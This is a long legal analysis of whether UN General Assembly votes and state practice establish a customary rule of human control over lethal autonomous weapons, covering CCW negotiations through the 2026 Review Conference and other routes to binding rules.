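The Court found that the law of armed conflict applies to all kinds of weapons, past, present and future, including those invented after its rules were made. It considered it significant that no state in the proceedings had argued otherwise. Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States had each told the Court that this law governed nuclear weapons. The prohibition that the Assembly reaffirmed in resolution 80/57 is a rule of this kind, so Russia is still bound by it despite voting against the resolution.

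A lawyer who relies on a resolution that restates existing law still has to prove the rule from treaties and practice. But a government that voted for the resolution has admitted the rule, so it will find it awkward to argue in court that the rule does not exist or never applied to the weapon in question.

General rules can also leave hard cases unsettled. The International Court of Justice found that humanitarian law applied to nuclear weapons, but its judges split seven to seven on what followed, and the President's casting vote decided the matter. The Court concluded that using nuclear weapons would "generally" be contrary to the law of armed conflict, but that it could not say definitively whether their use would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. Each side in the debate then quoted the part of the conclusion that it preferred.

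## Whether the votes and state practice show a customary rule on autonomous weapons

The three views differ on whether the yearly votes on autonomous weapons can show that states already accept a rule about them. The way to weigh the votes is the ICJ's 1996 test, which looks at the content of resolutions and the conditions of their adoption, but a customary rule also requires state practice.

Under the test for customary law, the resolutions are good evidence that humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons, but poor evidence of any rule specific to these weapons, such as a duty to keep a human in control of each attack.

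### Looking for a new rule in the text

One way to identify a new rule is to look for a sentence that a state could violate without violating any older law. Resolution 80/57 has almost no such sentences. Its "must not" language only repeats humanitarian law, and the Assembly left "the role of humans" undefined. The resolution also calls for completing the elements of an instrument, but if a government delayed that work in Geneva, no other government would consider the delay a breach of custom.

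The separate votes on paragraphs support the same conclusion. The United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) records votes on eleven paragraphs of the 2025 draft. No state requested a separate vote on the "must not" passage or the one on the role of humans, the two that sound most like law. Russia, the text's firmest opponent, told the committee which paragraphs it would oppose or abstain on, and named neither passage. Russia may agree with them or may think they don't constrain it, but in either case it felt no need to resist them.

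The anti-nuclear resolutions had much stronger content, and the ICJ still found no *opinio juris* in them.

A series of resolutions can also show belief in a legal rule developing over time, but the texts on autonomous weapons have not moved in that direction. In 2024, as Stop Killer Robots reported, the Assembly noted the Secretary-General's calls to "urgently conclude negotiations" on a binding instrument. In the 2025 draft, the Assembly notes calls to "commence" them. This is a small change in how the drafters described someone else's opinion, but if the series were moving towards a rule, its wording on the timetable for writing one would not normally weaken.

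The texts are far better evidence for the more general point that international law applies to these weapons. In the 2025 committee vote, 140 states supported the paragraph affirming this, none opposed it and nine abstained. Russia abstained because of the mention of human rights law, which it says applies only in peacetime. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *First Committee, 24th plenary meeting* (2025), Russia's delegate said that humanitarian law was "fully applicable" to autonomous weapons.

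Iran came closest to dissent, though on a different text, the military AI resolution. The United Nations' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025) records that Iran's delegate explained its abstention by calling it premature to claim that international law, including humanitarian law, was fully applicable to AI. That position is hard to reconcile with the ICJ's finding that the law of armed conflict covers future weapons as well as past ones. Iran is also only one state, and its delegate was speaking about AI in general.

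### Who voted no, and what they objected to

The table lists the states outside the majority. The 2023 names come from CADE, the 2024 names from the United Nations meeting summary, and the 2025 names from the official list of committee votes.

| Vote | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, First Committee | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia | China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
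| 2024, plenary | Belarus, North Korea, Russia | 15 states |
| 2025, First Committee | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Argentina, Burundi, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye |

The vote totals don't show how many states changed position, in both directions. India, Mali and Niger went from no in 2023 to yes in 2025, and the United Arab Emirates went from abstaining to yes. Israel went from abstaining to no. The United States voted yes in 2023 and 2024 but no in 2025, the largest loss of support for this series of resolutions.

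The American paragraph votes show that the new government in Washington no longer supported the process, though its view of existing law does not seem to have changed. The United States voted for seven of the eleven paragraphs, including the one affirming that international law applies. It voted against the paragraphs on the Secretary-General's calls for a binding instrument, the consultations held in New York, the request to complete elements "with a view to future negotiations", and the agenda item for 2026. All four concern further talks or a future treaty. The United States (2025), in a statement on that year's nuclear texts, linked its votes to the administration's priority of making the UN "more efficient and fit for purpose", which fits this pattern.

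Russia gave the fullest explanation. Its delegate said the sponsors were pushing states towards negotiations that they had not agreed were advisable. The delegate also said that humanitarian law needed no modernising for these weapons and that Russia opposed "artificial bans" on developing or using them. He or she argued that such weapons could outperform human-operated ones and make errors less likely, and objected to "subjective" imperatives such as ethical ones. A court looking for *opinio juris* would find evidence here against a customary rule on autonomous weapons, because Russia believes it is free to build and use them within the ordinary law of war.

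Israel voted no on the text as a whole, on the Secretary-General's calls and on the request to complete elements. It abstained on eight other paragraphs, including the one on international law. India voted yes on the text as a whole but abstained on the request to complete elements. India (2025) thanked the co-sponsors for trying to accommodate its concerns, but insisted that the CCW is the right forum, where military necessity can be balanced against humanitarian demands. India's vote became more favourable after the sponsors adjusted the text, so the shift is weak evidence that its view of the law had changed.

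Some of the yes votes came with conditions too. Britain spoke for fifteen states, among them Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Sweden, and said that any future negotiations must take place in the CCW and "must not prejudge the nature of their outcome". Thirteen of the fifteen then voted yes, while Poland and Türkiye abstained. Those thirteen wanted to leave open whether there would ever be a binding rule, so they were not voting to confirm that they were already bound by one.

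Even the sponsors tend to describe the rule as something still to come. Austria, which led the drafting, hosted a conference in Vienna in April 2024, and its summary committed supporters to working for an international legal instrument on autonomous weapons. In a speech at the New York consultations, Stop Killer Robots (2025) counted more than 120 states that had publicly affirmed the need for a new treaty to maintain "meaningful human control", and welcomed progress towards "creating new international law". States can call for a treaty where a customary rule already exists, as they did with genocide, but the Assembly has not affirmed any existing rule requiring human control over these weapons.

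The conditions of adoption are stronger for this series than for the anti-nuclear one, because none of its texts has drawn more than six votes against. But those six include two of the largest military powers, both heavily invested in these weapons, and China has not voted in favor. The Institut de Droit International called such votes "qualitatively significant".

### Stronger wording, fewer votes

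The 2025 resolution on nuclear command systems demands human control, which a state could fail to keep, but it won far fewer votes than the resolutions on autonomous weapons. According to the United Nations summary, six of the nine states that have nuclear weapons voted against it: Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States.

One Assembly text has nearly universal support but contains no new rule, while another contains something like a rule but was rejected by most of the states able to obey it. To count as evidence of custom, a single text would need both a rule and broad support, including from the states able to obey it.

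Any text on nuclear disarmament splits the Assembly, so it is more useful to compare two paragraphs within the text on autonomous weapons. In committee, the paragraph encouraging "further exchanges" passed by 142 votes to none, with 10 abstentions. The paragraph calling on CCW parties to complete elements for an instrument passed by 135 to 5, with 13 abstentions. The plenary gap was much the same (147–0–10 against 138–5–14), according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). The same delegates voted on both paragraphs on the same day. Japan, South Korea, Latvia, Lithuania, Nepal, Paraguay and Romania all supported the first paragraph in committee and abstained on the second. If a request to complete elements for an instrument loses that many states, a rule that "no weapon may select a human target" would probably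 lose more.

The nuclear vote also shows that a no vote is a poor guide to what a state does. In 2022 Britain, France and the United States told the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would maintain human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents affirmed the same need. Three years after their joint promise, the three Western governments voted against a resolution calling for such control. They do what the resolution calls for but don't accept that the Assembly or the law requires it, and without that acceptance a practice can last for decades without becoming custom.

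### What armies promise and what they use

Much the same is true of national policies on autonomous weapons. The best known is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires designers to build autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve certain types before development and again before fielding. The directive does not ban any type or require a person to approve each target, and the deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The directive is also department policy, which the department may rewrite.

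Britain's 2022 policy on military AI calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. China told the CCW parties in 2018 that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defined them so narrowly that hardly any real system would qualify. One criterion was that nobody could switch the weapon off. Both governments see some value in human involvement, but they mean different things by it, and neither has conceded that an army breaks a rule specific to autonomous weapons if it uses them without such involvement.

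The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and more than fifty states had endorsed it by the end of 2024. Russia and China have not endorsed it. Endorsing states agree, among other things, that senior officials should oversee high-consequence uses of AI, including in weapons, and that operators should be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The first version had a line on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons use, but the drafters dropped it before states began to sign up in November 2023. The declaration is expressly not legally binding, and it almost counts as evidence against a customary rule, because the endorsing states recorded that they were not accepting a legal duty.

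Military practice is harder to document, but it does not suggest a rule either. Since about 1980, warships have carried guns such as the American Phalanx, which can detect an incoming missile and fire at it without an order for each shot. Israel's Harpy drone, designed in the same era, circles an area looking for radar signals and dives at their source. Other states have not treated either weapon as unlawful. Decades of using such systems are hard to reconcile with a customary duty to have a human approve every attack. A plausible rule would need to be narrower, perhaps one against machines choosing people as targets.

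There is some evidence that states are approaching the use of weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. In 2021 the UN experts who monitored the arms embargo on Libya reported that forces aligned with the government in Tripoli had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones against retreating fighters in 2020, and described drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. They did not establish that any drone had picked out a person unaided, and the manufacturer denied that it could. In Ukraine both sides have drones that steer themselves over the last stretch after an operator has chosen the target, since jamming often cuts the radio link. Ukrainian military intelligence said in 2025 that a Russian model, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. In September 2026 The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) stated without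 qualification that countries were "already developing and using" such weapons.

How other governments react matters as much as the use itself, since protests are a sign of *opinio juris*. The experts on Libya reported the drones as a violation of the embargo, and governments largely did not raise the question of human control. Russia and Ukraine accuse each other of many war crimes, but they normally complain that a drone hit civilians, and rarely that nobody was steering it.

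In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that the army had used a system called Lavender in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about twenty seconds on a target before approving a strike. The army disputed this account and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. Because a person approved each strike, Lavender falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. It might still satisfy a rule requiring human control less well than a gun on a warship does, and a court applying such a rule would first have to decide what counts as human control.

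### Whose practice counts most

In 1969 the ICJ required that state practice include the conduct of "specially affected" states because their conduct is more relevant evidence of a customary rule. A landlocked country's silence proves little about the law of the sea, so a court examines the practice of coastal states more closely.

Governments have interpreted the term "specially affected states" in ways that suit them. When the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published a large study of customary humanitarian law in 2005, the United States replied that the study gave too much weight to states with little experience of war and too little to those with a lot. In a 2018 article, the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argued that the term covers the countries where wars take place, many of them in the Global South, as well as those with big armies. The International Law Commission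 warned that the term should not refer to the relative power of states.

The votes do not show a customary rule on autonomous weapons on either reading of "specially affected states". If these are the states that build and sell the weapons, the main ones include the United States, Russia, China, Israel and Türkiye, none of which voted yes in 2025. If they are the countries on the receiving end, the votes show more support. Libya voted yes, and Armenia, whose soldiers faced Azerbaijan's loitering munitions (drones that circle before they strike) in 2020, co-sponsored the text. But Ukraine, which probably has more experience of these drones than any other country, both as target and as maker, is not recorded as voting yes, voting no or abstaining in the 2025 committee vote. The states that did vote yes were also supporting a text with no new rule in it. Heller's reading would matter much more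 if the Assembly adopted a real prohibition, because the few producing states could not then claim that only their conduct counted.

### Russia as a persistent objector

The usual example of a persistent objector comes from a 1951 case between Britain and Norway. Britain argued that a state could not claim the waters of a bay by drawing a line across its mouth if the line was longer than ten miles. The ICJ found that this was not a general rule, and added that it would not have applied to Norway, because Norway had always opposed attempts to apply it to the Norwegian coast.

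If a customary duty of human control did emerge, Russia would have a strong claim to be exempt. It voted against the resolutions in 2023, 2024 and 2025, gave its reasons on the record, and continued to object in Geneva. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Russia would not accept even the word "negotiate" in the final report of the CCW's review conference.

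The American claim is weaker on the votes, since the United States backed the first two texts. Its lawyers would point out that those texts contained nothing to object to, and that in Geneva the United States had long preferred its own phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", to the "meaningful human control" that campaigners wanted. India objected first and voted yes later, so it would need to rely on its abstentions on individual paragraphs and on its statements about the CCW.

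Persistent objection differs from the idea of specially affected states. A single persistent objector exempts only itself, and the rule still binds other states. If most of the states that make and use a weapon object, there may be no general practice and so no rule. The states objecting on autonomous weapons are few but important enough that the second description fits better. Objecting also does not release a state from existing law, such as the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians. Most lawyers would add that a persistent objector cannot escape a peremptory norm, one of the few rules, such as the ban on genocide, from which no state may depart. Nobody has made a convincing case that human control is such a norm.

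### The argument that human control is already the law

The best reply to all this is that perhaps no new rule on autonomous weapons is needed, because existing law already rests on the assumption that humans decide whom to attack.

Humanitarian law forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who helped found an early campaign group on autonomous weapons, argued in the *International Review of the Red Cross* in 2012 that deciding what is excessive takes judgement, and that the law implicitly requires that judgement to be human. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions gives this argument some support, because its duties of precaution fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and its drafters can only have been thinking of people.

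States have come fairly close to agreeing. In 2019 the CCW's parties, Russia, China and the United States included, endorsed eleven guiding principles by consensus. Under one of them, "human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained", because accountability cannot pass to machines. That is firmer than anything in resolution 80/57, and it has the signature, so to speak, of every major military power. (The principles are not binding either.)

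The last support is the Martens clause, named after the Russian delegate who proposed it at the 1899 Hague peace conference. Under its 1977 version, where no treaty covers a case, people in war remain protected by established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The ICJ called the clause an effective means of dealing with rapid changes in military technology. Bonnie Docherty, writing for Human Rights Watch in 2018, argued that fully autonomous weapons fail on both humanity and public conscience, because a machine cannot feel compassion or respect a human life it is about to end, and because public opinion is against them. An Ipsos survey for the campaign, published in early 2021, found 61 per cent of people in 28 countries opposed to using such weapons.

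Michael Schmitt, an American specialist in the law of war and a critic of a ban, replied to campaigners in 2013 that the Martens clause is a safeguard for gaps in the law, and that detailed treaty rules on distinction, proportionality and precaution already cover autonomous weapons. Governments at the ICJ in 1996 disagreed about whether the clause could outlaw anything by itself. Britain said that it could not, and that a prohibition still required a customary rule. The Court invoked the clause but found no general ban on nuclear weapons, which are surely harder to reconcile with the public conscience than an autonomous drone. Polls are also weaker evidence of the public conscience than they look. The political scientist Michael Horowitz found in 2016 that American opposition to autonomous weapons fell when the question mentioned that they might protect US troops.

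The 2019 principle is about responsibility, and a commander can be responsible for a weapon without controlling it when it fires. The United States makes this argument, which is consistent with the wording the parties agreed on.

Asaro's point is harder to answer, and a modest version of it is probably right. Somebody has to make the proportionality judgement, and a commander who launches a drone with no idea of what it will find has not made it. But a human can make the judgement in advance. An officer who sends a munition to look for tanks over an empty stretch of road for twenty minutes has made a decision about that road and those twenty minutes. If the same officer releases it over a city for a month, it is very hard to see what the officer has decided. Somewhere between these cases the law stops giving a clear answer, and it has no specific rule on approving each target. The ICRC, whose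 views on humanitarian law carry as much weight as anyone's, has called since 2021 for new binding rules on autonomous weapons, apparently because it does not trust the existing ones to settle the matter.

On the generous view, the votes reflect an old binding rule that requires enough human judgement for an attack to comply with humanitarian law.

### What would change the answer

Several kinds of evidence would make a specific rule on human control more plausible, and the Assembly could supply some of them. The most obvious is a resolution paragraph saying that states are obliged to keep a defined kind of control. For years, objectors could answer that states had not agreed on a definition of the weapons, and Iran gave this as a reason for abstaining in 2025. That objection is weaker now, since 128 states agreed in September 2026 on a text defining the weapons, as The Express Tribune reported.

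The vote on such a paragraph would matter less than the explanations states gave for their votes. A dozen governments saying "we vote yes because the law already requires this" would count for more than another 160 silent votes, and a yes or even an abstention from the United States, China or Israel would count for a good deal. If the United States restated its directive's policy standard as law in its law of war manual, that would count for more than any resolution. A defence ministry lawyer's rejection of a new weapon because it left too little to its operator would also count for more than any resolution if the ministry published the reason, which states seldom do.

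If governments that vote for the resolutions every year began to buy drones that choose human targets, and defended doing so, a future court would probably discount their votes as evidence of a customary rule.

The most telling evidence would come from how states respond to an incident. Suppose that a drone acting alone killed a group of people, other states accused the government that owned it of breaching a duty of human control, and that government falsely claimed that an operator had approved the strike. By lying, the government would come close to admitting that human control was required.

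## How a recommendation can lead to binding rules

A government that lied about a drone strike might help a customary rule to form, but campaigners cannot rely on that. Most governments that want a binding rule on autonomous weapons would rather negotiate a treaty, and they disagree about whether the Assembly's yearly resolutions bring one closer. Supporters see the resolutions as an early step towards a treaty. Sceptics suspect that the votes have become a substitute for one, because a government can vote yes every year and tell its public that it has acted without taking on any legal duty.

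Some General Assembly recommendations have led to binding rules, but others have not. In 1963 the Assembly adopted principles on outer space, and a treaty followed in just over three years. Since 1982 it has asked the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva body that works by consensus, to negotiate a convention against the use of nuclear weapons, but the Conference has never started those negotiations.

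A recommendation can lead to binding rules by four main routes. The table lists them, along with an advisory opinion, which can clarify existing law but creates no new rule.

| Route | Who can stop it | Whom the result binds |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration first, treaty later | In practice, the states whose conduct matters most | States that join the treaty |
| Treaty conference that the Assembly convenes | No single state, unless the conference works by consensus | States that join the treaty |
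| New protocol to the CCW | Any party to the CCW | CCW parties that accept the protocol |
| Security Council resolution | Any permanent member | All UN members |
| ICJ advisory opinion | No single state | Nobody, though the law it describes already binds states |

### From a declaration to a treaty

In October 1963, the General Assembly adopted resolution 1884, which called on states not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. On 13 December, it unanimously adopted resolution 1962, a declaration of legal principles for outer space. Under the declaration, no state could claim territory in space, and each state would be responsible for its nationals' activities there and liable for damage from its launches. Diplomats then incorporated both resolutions into the Outer Space Treaty. The Assembly commended the draft treaty in December 1966, states began to sign it on 27 January 1967, and it entered into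 force that October.

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty repeated much of the General Assembly's 1963 declaration on outer space nearly word for word, so the main change was in legal status. A government that put a nuclear bomb in orbit in 1965 would have ignored a recommendation, but a party to the treaty that did so in 1968 would have broken the law. The treaty binds only its parties, now more than 110 states, though many lawyers think its basic rules have become customary law that binds all states.

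The 1963 outer space principles quickly became a binding treaty because the United States and the Soviet Union had settled the main points between themselves. Both told the Assembly in 1963 that they would respect the principles, and neither had a bomb in orbit to give up. By contrast, Russia and the United States vote against the resolutions on autonomous weapons, and their armed forces are buying these weapons.

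Declarations can also take much longer to become treaties. The Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, and the two covenants that turned it into treaty law entered into force in 1976.

### Treaties that the Assembly set in motion

The Assembly can also organise the treaty talks itself. In December 2006 it voted by 153 to 1, with 24 abstentions, to ask for states' views on an arms trade treaty and to set up a group of experts. Only the United States voted against. Three years later the Assembly voted by 151 to 1, with 20 abstentions, to hold a negotiating conference in 2012. The United States voted in favour, on the condition that the conference would work by consensus.

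The consensus rule nearly prevented the treaty's adoption. The 2012 conference ended without an agreed text after the United States, Russia and others asked for more time. The Assembly called a second conference for March 2013, again requiring consensus, and Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the result on its last day. The treaty's supporters then took the same text to the Assembly, where three states could not block it, and on 2 April the Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

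The Arms Trade Treaty entered into force in December 2014. It requires its parties to assess arms exports and to refuse them in certain cases, such as when they know the buyer would use the arms for genocide. China abstained in the Assembly's 2013 vote but joined the treaty in 2020. Russia has never signed. The United States signed, then told the UN in 2019 that it did not intend to become a party. Two of the world's biggest arms exporters are therefore outside the treaty, regardless of how they voted in the Assembly.

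The Assembly did not require consensus for the treaty banning nuclear weapons, even at the start. In resolution 71/258, adopted on 23 December 2016 by 113 votes to 35 with 13 abstentions, it decided to convene a conference in 2017 under the Assembly's rules of procedure, which allow votes. The conference adopted the treaty on 7 July 2017 by 122 votes to 1 (the Netherlands), with 1 abstention (Singapore). The treaty entered into force in January 2021 and has more than seventy parties.

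None of the nine states with nuclear weapons took part in the conference that negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and none has joined the treaty. NATO's members declared in 2017 that they would not accept any argument that it contributed to customary law. For now the treaty binds only states that had already chosen not to have nuclear weapons, though it repeats a few general rules, such as the ban on attacking civilians, that bind all states regardless of the treaty.

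Each treaty depended on a paragraph in which the Assembly used its power over its own work to convene a conference. The Assembly has not done this for autonomous weapons and has left the subject to the CCW.

### How the CCW makes law

The CCW is a framework treaty. Its five protocols contain the specific rules, on subjects such as blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war, and a protocol on autonomous weapons would be the sixth (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Each protocol binds only the parties that accept it, and a new one enters into force six months after twenty states have accepted it.

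The parties decide by consensus, so in practice one objection is enough to stop a proposal. They adopted their latest protocol in 2003. They sometimes do very little between review conferences, which take place about every five years. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* reports that the 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes and had no general debate.

The Group of Governmental Experts worked under a 2023 mandate to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". In the Government of the Netherlands briefing *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a Dutch diplomat called this wording a carefully crafted formula. The phrase "without prejudging its nature" let governments that wanted a treaty and those that wanted voluntary guidelines work on the same text.

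### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The experts met for thirty days over three years and adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Their Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented it to a preparatory meeting the following week, for which the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* is an automatic transcript. The agreed elements cover five subjects:

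- what counts as a lethal autonomous weapons system;
- the application of humanitarian law, with related prohibitions;
- a requirement of control and human judgement in order to comply with that law;
- measures to reduce risk over a weapon's life, so that users can understand its likely effects;
- responsibility and accountability.

The requirement of control and human judgement is stronger than anything the Assembly has adopted on these weapons, and the United States and Russia both accepted it. But Italy's delegate said that states may exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly", which could allow an officer to set the limits of a mission and then let the weapon choose its targets within them. The Russian delegate called human control important but said that its forms and methods "should be left up to states to decide".

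Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had made last-minute changes and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Panama regretted that the text had lost practical guidance on how to apply human judgement, and pointed out that the elements are not binding. France listed subjects that still needed work, including legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a system's ability to change its own mission.

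The experts asked the Review Conference in November to endorse the elements, "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", and to decide by consensus what the group should do next.

### What governments wanted next

At the preparatory meeting, governments wanted different mandates, and the European states were themselves divided. Austria said that another mandate merely to deliberate would not solve anything and asked for one to negotiate a protocol. South Africa also wanted a clear negotiating mandate. Switzerland wanted a legally binding instrument but was open to combining binding rules with political commitments. France was willing to negotiate an instrument but would also accept whatever could win consensus. Britain asked for a mandate with broad support and did not call for a treaty.

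Russia wanted the expert group to remain "a forum for discussions" and saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. The United States praised the report and asked for several more years to work out how existing law applies, with voluntary exchanges on national practice. China wanted a mandate acceptable to all. India favoured further deliberation, including on how states were putting the agreed elements into effect.

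Two written proposals followed in October. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiation in 2027, with a draft protocol that year. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was due to chair the relevant committee at the Review Conference, suggested a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Both proposals aimed at a protocol, and so at binding rules.

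On 29 October the First Committee approved the 2026 draft on autonomous weapons by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. In 2025 the Assembly had asked the CCW's parties only to complete elements "with a view to future negotiations". The 2026 draft called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". This wording was clearly stronger, and support did not fall as a result.

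The ICRC had already told the experts in a working paper that their August draft, written before the final cuts, was a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a binding instrument. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called in 2023 for states to conclude such an instrument by 2026.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked its agenda on the first day. In *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said the dispute was over the European Union's speaking rights. According to Rauf, the delegates never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure and met informally all week.

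By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* had counted a large majority in favour of a treaty. That would have been enough under majority voting, but the delegates spent two nights looking for wording that every government could accept. Løvold's newsletter, which comes from a group that campaigns for a treaty, followed the drafts. On Friday afternoon the text proposed negotiating a "framework protocol". The next version proposed a mixed instrument, partly binding and partly not, that states would presume to be a protocol, and a later one dropped that presumption. At about two on Saturday morning the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone by half past three.

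On 21 November the parties approved a mandate for the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. The mandate is in the draft final document, CCW/CONF.VII/CRP.1/Rev.1. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The parties will decide that by consensus as well.

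Governments and campaigners read the same sentence differently. The Swiss foreign ministry called it a "significant step forward in the field of humanitarian disarmament" in a press release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the glass could be half full or half empty. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

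The weak word in the Geneva mandate is "instrument". Concern about "elaborate" is probably overdone, since in 2019 the Assembly, on Russia's own proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and in 2024 it adopted the resulting convention. A committee told to elaborate a convention knows that it is writing a treaty, but the experts in Geneva may spend two years on a text without knowing whether it will be binding. Governments that dislike a draft rule can withhold their agreement until they know. The new mandate is still some progress, because the group's old job was to formulate elements of an instrument and its new one is to write the instrument.

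The outcome is a fairly clear test of how much an Assembly recommendation can achieve. In the last week of October, 163 states backed a call for negotiations. Three weeks later, the body they had addressed met, with most of the same governments present, and declined to use the word "negotiations".

### Legislation by the Security Council

The Security Council could make a rule for every UN member at once, because members have promised under Article 25 of the Charter to carry out its decisions. It has come close to general legislation a few times. In September 2001 it ordered all states to criminalise the financing of terrorism. On 28 April 2004, without a treaty conference or ratification by any parliament, it unanimously adopted resolution 1540, which bars states from supporting non-state actors that try to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and requires every state to adopt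 and enforce laws against such attempts.

When the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in 2004, several governments objected that its fifteen members should not make law for all other states. The resolution has lasted anyway, partly because it required very little of the permanent members, who did not want terrorists to acquire a nuclear bomb and kept their own arsenals.

A Security Council rule on autonomous weapons would restrict the armed forces of the states that have to approve it, and any of the five permanent members could veto it. Russia and the United States already oppose even the General Assembly's mild requests. A resolution requiring a human decision before each strike has no realistic chance of passing.

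A narrower rule modelled on resolution 1540 is easier to imagine. The Council could order states to keep autonomous weapons away from armed groups, a concern the Assembly raised in resolution 79/62. All five permanent members might see an advantage in such a rule, but it would leave national armies free to use the weapons. It would also be harder to enforce than resolution 1540, because small drones don't require controlled materials such as uranium and hobbyists can buy much of the hardware.

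The Security Council held an open debate on conflict and technological change on 24 November 2026, three days after the Geneva conference ended. There Spoljaric (2026), in *ICRC president*, argued that no weapon or method of war should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control. However, a debate creates no duties, and holding one is very far from adopting a resolution under Chapter VII.

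### Asking the Court what the law already is

Under Article 96 of the Charter, the Assembly may ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion on any legal question, and no state can veto the request. The Assembly requested an opinion on nuclear weapons on 15 December 1994 by 78 votes to 43, with 38 abstentions, and treated that majority as enough although it fell just short of two thirds of the votes cast. The Court refused to answer a similar question that the World Health Organization had put in 1993, because the legality of a weapon was outside the organisation's field, so a request from the Assembly is safer.

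The Court replied on 8 July 1996, about nineteen months after the request. It left the hardest case, extreme self-defence, undecided, but it went beyond the Assembly's question. As the United Nations University's *Request for an Advisory Opinion* (2024) notes, the Court found an obligation to pursue in good faith, and to conclude, negotiations on nuclear disarmament.

The International Court of Justice unanimously recognized a duty to negotiate nuclear disarmament, but disarmament did not follow. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear bombs, sued the nuclear powers for failing to negotiate. Most of them had not accepted the Court's jurisdiction. In 2016 the Court dismissed the three cases that went forward, the one against Britain by the President's casting vote, because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands sued. A similar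 duty to negotiate on autonomous weapons is unlikely, because the Court relied on a promise in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) contains nothing like it.

An opinion could be very useful on existing law. The votes and state practice leave open how much human judgement an attack needs to comply with humanitarian law, and governments have given vague and incompatible answers. The Court could say whether the duties of those who "plan or decide upon" an attack can pass to a machine, and whether a commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will strike has met those duties. The elements agreed in September 2026 would help, since the Assembly could now describe the weapons in words that the military powers have accepted.

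The wording of any question put to the International Court of Justice would matter a great deal. "Are autonomous weapons lawful?" would invite the answer that it depends on the weapon and where it is used, which is already well known. In 1996 the Court said that it lacked the facts to judge whether small, low-yield nuclear weapons could be used lawfully. Facts about software go out of date faster, so a question about the duties of commanders would stay relevant longer than one about machines.

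Asking the Court for an opinion also carries a risk for those who want a treaty. If the Court said that existing law already covers the weapons adequately, Russia and the United States would cite the opinion for decades. If it said that the law requires human control, they could reply that the opinion does not bind them. Even so, military lawyers in many countries would have to consider it when they review new weapons, and a government that disagreed would have to argue against the Court, not only against campaigners.

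### Geneva or New York

If the Security Council will not act and the International Court of Justice can only clarify existing law, a new rule needs a treaty, and states disagree about where to negotiate it. The General Assembly's main advantage is that no single state can block a treaty there. States outside the CCW could also join the talks, including Iran, a major maker of drones. The Assembly can also act quickly. It called for a conference on a nuclear ban, which produced a treaty less than seven months later. In 2013 it adopted the Arms Trade Treaty five days after three states had blocked it.

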